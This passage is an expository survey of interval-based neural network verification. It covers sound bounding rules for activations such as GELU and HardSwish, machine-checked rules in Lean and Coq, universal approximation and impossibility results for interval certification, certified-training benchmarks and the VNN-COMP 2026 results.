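The lines themselves are sound. GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at 0, so GELU(x) lies between x/2 and 0 for negative x and between x/2 and x for positive x. When l < 0 < u, the rule uses x/2 as the lower line and the line through the curve's endpoints as the upper one. The upper line is positive at x = 0, so between 0 and u it is at least x · Φ(u), which is at least x · Φ(x). Between l and 0, it is at least x · Φ(l), which is at least x · Φ(x) because x is negative.

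This may explain why the mistake caused no visible trouble. In ConstraintFlow's rule for a linear layer, the verifier substitutes lines backwards to the network's inputs. If a linear layer follows every GELU, the wrong numbers may never enter the final bound. They would matter in a verifier that uses plain intervals, or in a network that multiplies two GELU outputs.

The version published in June 2026 repeats the claim that GELU is monotonic. It also adds hand-written fallback rules in case a search fails, and describes them as trivially sound. The fallback for HardSwish is unsound because it uses only the endpoints. On [−3, 0] it returns [0, 0], but HardSwish(−1.5) is −0.375. The fallback for GELU is sound because it returns the whole real line. Gu and colleagues report that no search needed a fallback.

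The GELU mistake got through at the one step that people checked instead of Z3, so it doesn't cast doubt on the rules that Z3 checked. HardSwish has the same kind of dip as GELU but consists of polynomials, so Z3 can handle it and would reject an endpoint rule. The rules Z3 checked still depend on ProveSound correctly translating each operation into conditions for Z3, and they hold only for real arithmetic.

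Gu and colleagues also say that the literature has no sound rule of this kind for GELU. Shi and colleagues had already verified GELU networks with linear bounds in 2024, so the claim could be true only of rules in DeepPoly's format that cover all boxes at once.

The published version adds an interval rule for the derivative of the sigmoid. Llama 4 Maverick took 25 rounds on average to find this rule. The derivative rises until x = 0, where it reaches 0.25, and then falls. The rule therefore computes both bounds from the endpoints when the interval lies entirely on one side of 0, and uses 0.25 as the upper bound when the interval contains 0. Gu and colleagues also checked this rule by hand, and this time the case distinction is correct.

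### Proving rules in Lean

A proof checker can handle functions that Z3 can't, because a person or a program supplies the proof and the checker only has to confirm each step. Gu and colleagues note that their method could use Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) instead of Z3.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network library built inside Lean. Developers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to another format and give that file to a verifier. If the export changes the padding or the attention mask, the proof applies to a different network from the one that runs. In TorchLean, the ordinary run and the verifier instead use the same graph. Each node names an operation, and Lean contains a definition of what that operation computes.

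To prove an interval rule, we state its soundness as a theorem about that definition. For ReLU:

if l ≤ x ≤ u, then max(0, l) ≤ max(0, x) ≤ max(0, u).

Lean can prove this in one line because ReLU is monotone. The same statement for GELU with the endpoint rule would imply GELU(−2) ≤ GELU(−1), which is false, so it could not be proved in Lean.

A general theorem then lifts these local results to the whole graph, by the same induction as the fundamental theorem. If every operation is on the supported list and the graph is well formed, then for every input in the box, the value at each node lies in its computed interval. TorchLean lists these operations as covered:

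- inputs and constants;
- addition, subtraction and entry-by-entry multiplication;
- linear layers and multiplication by a fixed matrix;
- ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid, the sine and the cosine.

The list covers an ordinary fully connected network. It doesn't include division, softmax, layer normalisation or GELU, so it doesn't cover a transformer. TorchLean can compute bounds for a small transformer as a demonstration, but the theorem doesn't apply to those bounds. The manual warns that some rules outside the list, especially for functions like exp, are heuristics and may be unsound. Users therefore have to check that their operations are on the list, because the program can return an interval even when they aren't.

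### What TorchLean checks and what it assumes

TorchLean can also check results from outside verifiers. For example, α,β-CROWN, which may spend hours choosing slopes and splits, can export the linear bounds for each node to a file. Lean then recomputes the bounds from the same slopes and compares the numbers. This check takes only one pass through the graph, even though finding good slopes is difficult.

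The file also records, for each ReLU, whether the verifier treated it as active, inactive or undecided. If a ReLU's input y lies in [−1, 2] and the file marks the ReLU as active, Lean rejects the file, because an active ReLU must have no negative inputs. For a branch where y lies in [0.3, 2], Lean accepts the mark and uses max(0, y) = y.

Lean allows a small difference between its own numbers and the exported ones, because the exported decimals are rounded. The bounds that Lean recomputed are safer to rely on. Some exported files contain only the final result for each branch, without the calculation behind it. Lean can check that such a file is consistent, but it has to assume that the bounds are right. The proof also does not cover the search that chose the branches.

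Other assumptions concern the computer. The soundness theorem requires that the arithmetic in the interval run match its intended meaning, so an ordinary float32 run needs a separate argument about rounding, based on TorchLean's float32 model. Code for graphics processors runs outside Lean, and George and colleagues test it but do not prove it correct. TorchLean can call the ball arithmetic library Arb for bounds on functions such as exp, but Arb's results must then be assumed correct.

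### Coq's interval tactic

Guillaume Melquiond's CoqInterval library takes a different approach. A user writes an inequality about real numbers and calls a command, or *tactic*, named `interval`, which tries to prove it by interval arithmetic. For example, a user might want to show that

x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) ≥ −0.28 for every x in [−2, 0].

This is SiLU, whose minimum is about −0.2785. Evaluating the expression once gives a lower bound of only −1. The user can have the tactic split the interval, bound the derivative or use Taylor models until the bound is tight enough.

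The library contains rules for the usual functions, including exp, the logarithm, the square root and the sine, each proved for all intervals. The arithmetic runs inside the proof checker with safe rounding, so the user doesn't have to trust a separate numerical program. GELU uses the error function, which is not built in, so a user would first have to bound the error function with built-in functions.

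Each call to the tactic proves one inequality on one box, which suits a formula with a few variables, such as the error bound for a polynomial or one case of a new activation rule. A network with millions of operations needs something like TorchLean's graph theorem, whose single proof covers every supported network. The two approaches can be combined, since a tactic of this kind could prove the numerical facts that a new local rule requires.

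### Planting counterexamples

Most verifiers have no machine-checked rules, so their users have to rely on tests. On ordinary benchmarks, a false proof can go unnoticed. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* presents a benchmark designed to expose such proofs. Its designers train each network to mislabel a chosen input in the box and to resist the usual attacks, which follow the network's slopes to search for such inputs. The designers therefore know that the property is false and that any verifier reporting a proof is wrong, but a verifier can't easily find the mislabeled input by searching. The benchmark exposed bugs in established verifiers as well as errors that its designers had deliberately inserted.

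Hiding the counterexample matters because many verifiers run an attack before they try to prove anything. If the attack succeeds, the verifier gives the right answer without using its bounds.

Even on this benchmark, an unsound rule shows up only if the network uses that operation, its inputs reach the faulty case, and all the other bounds are tight enough for the verifier to complete the false proof. The endpoint rule for GELU, for instance, would pass any benchmark of ReLU networks. It could also pass one with GELU networks if the verifier used only the lines. Anyone who adds an operation should therefore plant counterexamples for that operation, such as an input at the bottom of GELU's dip, and run the verifier with its attack switched off.

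## What interval analysis can and cannot prove about neural networks

Whether interval analysis can prove a true property of a network depends on both the function the network computes and how the network computes it.

Take the ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two small ReLU networks compute it exactly:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

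For x in [0, 2], the first network gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The second uses x only once and gives the exact range, [0, 1]. So interval analysis can prove that the ramp stays between 0 and 1 with the second network but not the first.

### Every continuous function has a network with tight interval bounds

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a good choice of network always exists. Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network with the following property on every box in the region. If the range of f on the box is [l, u], the interval run returns an interval that

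- lies inside [l − δ, u + δ], and
- contains [l + δ, u − δ], if that interval isn't empty.

When the box is a single point, this is the classical universal approximation theorem, which states that networks can approximate any continuous function. The classical theorem doesn't guarantee tight bounds, since the first ramp network matches its function exactly and still has loose ones.

The construction cuts f into horizontal slices. Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.2. We use ten slices of height 0.1 and build a small network for each one that outputs roughly 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it. The sum of the ten outputs, multiplied by 0.1, approximates f.

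On a box where f ranges from 0.42 to 0.58, the construction guarantees an output of exactly 1 for the three lowest slices and exactly 0 for the three highest. The other four may each return anything in [0, 1], so the total lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Only about four slices near the ends of the range can add this kind of error, however many slices there are.

Each slice's network adds up "bumps" on a grid, one for each rectangle of grid cells on which f is above the slice, and caps the sum at 1. A bump equals 1 on its rectangle and drops to 0 just outside it. If an input box lies inside one of these rectangles, that bump returns exactly [1, 1]. The other bumps can't lower the sum, so the capped result is exactly 1.

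This requires rectangles of every size. If we used only single cells, a box that straddled two cells could get [0, 1] from each bump, and the lower bound would be 0.

The number of rectangles makes the network enormous. If the grid divides each side into 10 parts, a rectangle can span any of 55 intervals along each side. With m inputs, a slice may need up to 55ᵐ bumps, which is 3,025 for two inputs and about 10¹³⁶⁴ for a 784-pixel image.

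Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to any *squashable* activation. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different values on the far left and far right, or if we can build such a function from it. Sigmoid and tanh qualify directly, and ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) has this shape. Scaling up the input of such a function brings it as close to a step as we like, and subtracting one step from another gives a bump. For ReLU, each bump takes only 4m + 2 neurons, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially.

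The theorem implies that if a trained network is accurate and robust, with margins larger than the tolerance, there is another network with nearly the same outputs that interval analysis can prove robust. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimisation failed.

### Why such networks are hard to find

Wang and colleagues also show that there is probably no fast way to convert an arbitrary network into one with tight interval bounds. For networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, they consider the problem of finding an interval whose endpoints are within δ of the endpoints of the network's range. This problem is NP-hard for every δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the interval [1/2, 1/2] always works.

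The proof uses the same kind of true-or-false puzzle as the hardness proof for polynomials. It turns the puzzle into a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the puzzle has a solution and at most 1/2 − δ if it doesn't. Even a rough estimate, within δ of the maximum, would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can convert every network into one that computes nearly the same function and has accurate interval bounds. If such a program existed, a single interval run on the new network would estimate the range of the old one, and estimating that range is NP-hard.

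This is a worst-case result about networks that may encode difficult puzzles. It doesn't rule out finding certifiable networks for ordinary images, and it doesn't cover training a network to be certifiable from the start.

### Three points that defeat every ReLU network

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a limit that holds for networks of any size, however they are trained. Its data set has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labeled negative and 0 labeled positive. A network classifies a point correctly if its output has the right sign.

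Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius ε around them don't touch when ε is below 1. A network is *completely robust* if its output has the correct sign throughout all three intervals for every ε below 1. It is *completely provable* if interval analysis also proves this for every such ε. The theorem is that no ReLU network is completely provable on these three points.

The function 1 − |x| is completely robust. As a ReLU network, it is

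1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

On [−ε, ε], both ReLUs lie in [0, ε], so interval analysis bounds the output by [1 − 2ε, 1]. This proves the positive label only for ε below 0.5. The true minimum is 1 − ε. The interval bound is lower because interval analysis subtracts the maximum of each ReLU, although the two are never both positive for the same input.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this loss of precision with a deeper network. Its true output has the correct sign everywhere in [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3], but interval analysis returns [−1, 1] for all three. The precision is lost after the second linear layer, where the boxes computed from two of the input intervals overlap even though the network's actual values do not.

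A better network can get closer to the limit. Let s(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(−5x)), which is 0 up to x = −0.2 and then rises to 1 at x = 0. Consider

2s(x + 0.9) − 2s(x − 1.1) − 1.

This function steps up around −1 and back down around 1. For ε = 0.9, interval analysis gives exactly −1, 1 and −1 on the three intervals, which proves every label. At ε = 0.95, it gives [0, 1] on the middle interval, so the proof fails even though the true minimum there is 0.5. If both steps are made ten times steeper, still centred on −1 and 1, the proof does not fail until ε = 0.995.

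For every ReLU network, interval analysis fails to prove robustness on [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1. A completely robust network changes sign at −1 and at 1, so its output is 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove, operation by operation, that interval analysis of such a network must then give an output interval containing 0 for some input interval strictly between −1 and 1. That input interval fits inside [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1. Since interval analysis of ReLU networks is inclusion isotonic, the output interval for [−ε, ε] also contains 0, and the proof fails for that ε.

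In the step network, the first step is partly down near −1 and the second is partly up near 1. No single input produces both effects, but interval analysis combines them, which gives the 0.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Baader and colleagues, in which we choose the tolerance before the network. For each fixed radius below 1, some network is provable at that radius. But as ε approaches 1, the smallest output on [−ε, ε] shrinks towards 0, so it eventually falls below any fixed tolerance.

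The limit also depends on which operations are available. If the absolute value is a primitive operation with an exact interval rule, then 1 − |x| uses x only once, and the interval run returns [1 − ε, 1] for the middle point, which is a complete proof. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems extend to monotone bounded activations but not to the absolute value. In their preliminary experiments, however, switching to such activations did not make networks easier to train or certify.

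### One hidden layer is not enough

For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit. Their data points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius a up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust on ⌈2/a⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈2/a⌉ is 2/a rounded up to a whole number. This threshold is nine points for a = 0.5 and 25 for a = 0.1.

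This happens because slopes accumulate. Once a ReLU in the only hidden layer switches on as x increases, it stays on and adds a constant slope from there onwards. Turning the output around requires another ReLU with an opposite and larger slope. These slopes nearly cancel in ordinary evaluation, but interval evaluation adds their absolute values, so the bounds get wider with every turn. Some ReLUs can switch on towards the left instead, which splits the accumulated slopes between the two directions, but with enough points the bounds still become too wide at one end or the other.

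A second hidden layer removes this obstacle. The steps in the earlier example level off, and a step adds no width once it is level. By adding more steps, we can prove robustness at radius 0.9 for any number of alternating points.

Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they present them as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of real networks. Image benchmarks fix one radius and use networks with several layers. If the boxes around differently labelled training images don't touch, the theorem of Baader and colleagues gives a network that intervals can certify on all those images. The practical obstacles are more likely to be the network's size, the difficulty of finding it, and its accuracy on new images.

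### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare training methods on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet). Their method, AD-CERT, combines the IBP loss with *adversarial training*, which trains on perturbed images found by an attack. It also uses a "teacher", a network of the same architecture trained only adversarially.

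The table shows percentages of test images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the perturbation is the largest change allowed to each pixel.

| Images | Perturbation | IBP: ordinary accuracy | IBP: certified | AD-CERT: ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT: certified | Teacher: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.87 | 98.26 | 99.25 | 98.53 | 99.47 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54 | 93.80 | 98.85 | 93.98 | 99.43 |
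| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49 | 55.99 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 73.55 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77 | 19.82 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 46.78 |

On digits, training for certification lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 points below its teacher's and more than 40 below that of the best ordinary networks, which exceed 95%. But the teachers are practically impossible to certify. For each of them, α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

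At 8/255, loose bounds at verification time explain little of the shortfall. The AD-CERT network classified 36.69% of the test images correctly under a strong set of attacks, and the verifier certified 35.84%. At most 0.85% of the images could therefore be robust but unproven. The network misclassified the other 63.31%, either before or after an attack. At 2/255, the difference between the attack and verification results is 3.3% of the images.

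Certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly improved since plain IBP. The highest figure in the comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised architecture with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change.

Comparisons like these also depend on how carefully researchers tune each method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave four methods the same automated tuning, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark, and looked for all the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the methods were close, and plain IBP was among the best for anyone who preferred higher ordinary accuracy. At the smaller perturbations, two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, had the best trade-offs.

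Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are probably too high, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. In the team's own tests, tuning on separate images always gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Melis and colleagues report that methods that train with tighter bounds on the worst-case loss, such as linear bounds, consistently do worse than IBP-based training, even though a tighter bound seems like a better training target.

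One explanation is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. For example, CROWN and DeepPoly use 0 as the lower line for ReLU on [−1, 0.99]. If a small change in the weights moves the interval to [−1, 1.01], the lower line becomes x, and the lower bound drops from 0 to −1. The interval rule gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases. Training adjusts weights in small steps based on the slope of the loss, and that slope does not reflect such jumps.

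Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) also discourages weights that cancel more strongly than training with linear bounds does, because plain intervals can't account for any of the cancellation that linear bounds partly capture. Studies that Melis and colleagues review found that IBP training brings interval bounds closer to the exact ones, unlike training with other bounds.

That pressure reduces accuracy, so newer methods weaken it. SABR computes interval bounds over a smaller box around a perturbed image found by an attack. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on such an image. Either method's loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier proves them after training.

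Melis and colleagues tried eight weights for the IBP part of AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. So a small amount of interval training helps a lot, but a network without enough of it is very hard to certify.

### What the leading verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so an unsound rule could be very expensive. The benchmarks cover a wide range of networks:

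| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Operations besides linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ReLU |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | softmax, products |
| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | ReLU |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | ReLU, max-pooling |

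These figures describe the problems given to the tools, not just those they solved. In some of the VGGNet-16 problems, only one pixel changes. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make them easier to verify.

None of the top three tools relies on plain intervals alone. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The runner-up, vibecheck, uses linear bounds, zonotopes and exact optimisation. PyRAT, which came third, uses several kinds of zonotope.

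But the lines that bound a nonlinear operation still depend on its input interval. α,β-CROWN tightens those lines by splitting such intervals with the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues.

One entrant, Agate, used plain interval bounds, together with an attack and splitting of the input box, and came last. This is weak evidence against intervals, since Agate was an early version and a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. A better comparison might be SuperSimple, which came ninth. It is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting.

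Even the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, struggles with some networks trained to be certifiable. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, on which the tool timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 test problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The timeout rate was 14.3% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, but only 1.3% for the same architecture at 8/255. The narrower network at 2/255 had a timeout rate of 6.6% and a higher certified accuracy than the wide one (66.04% compared with 60.28%), although its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower.

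The long time limits may not be worthwhile for comparing training methods. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left their CIFAR-10 comparisons unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They argue that research on certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer runs to certify a few more images.
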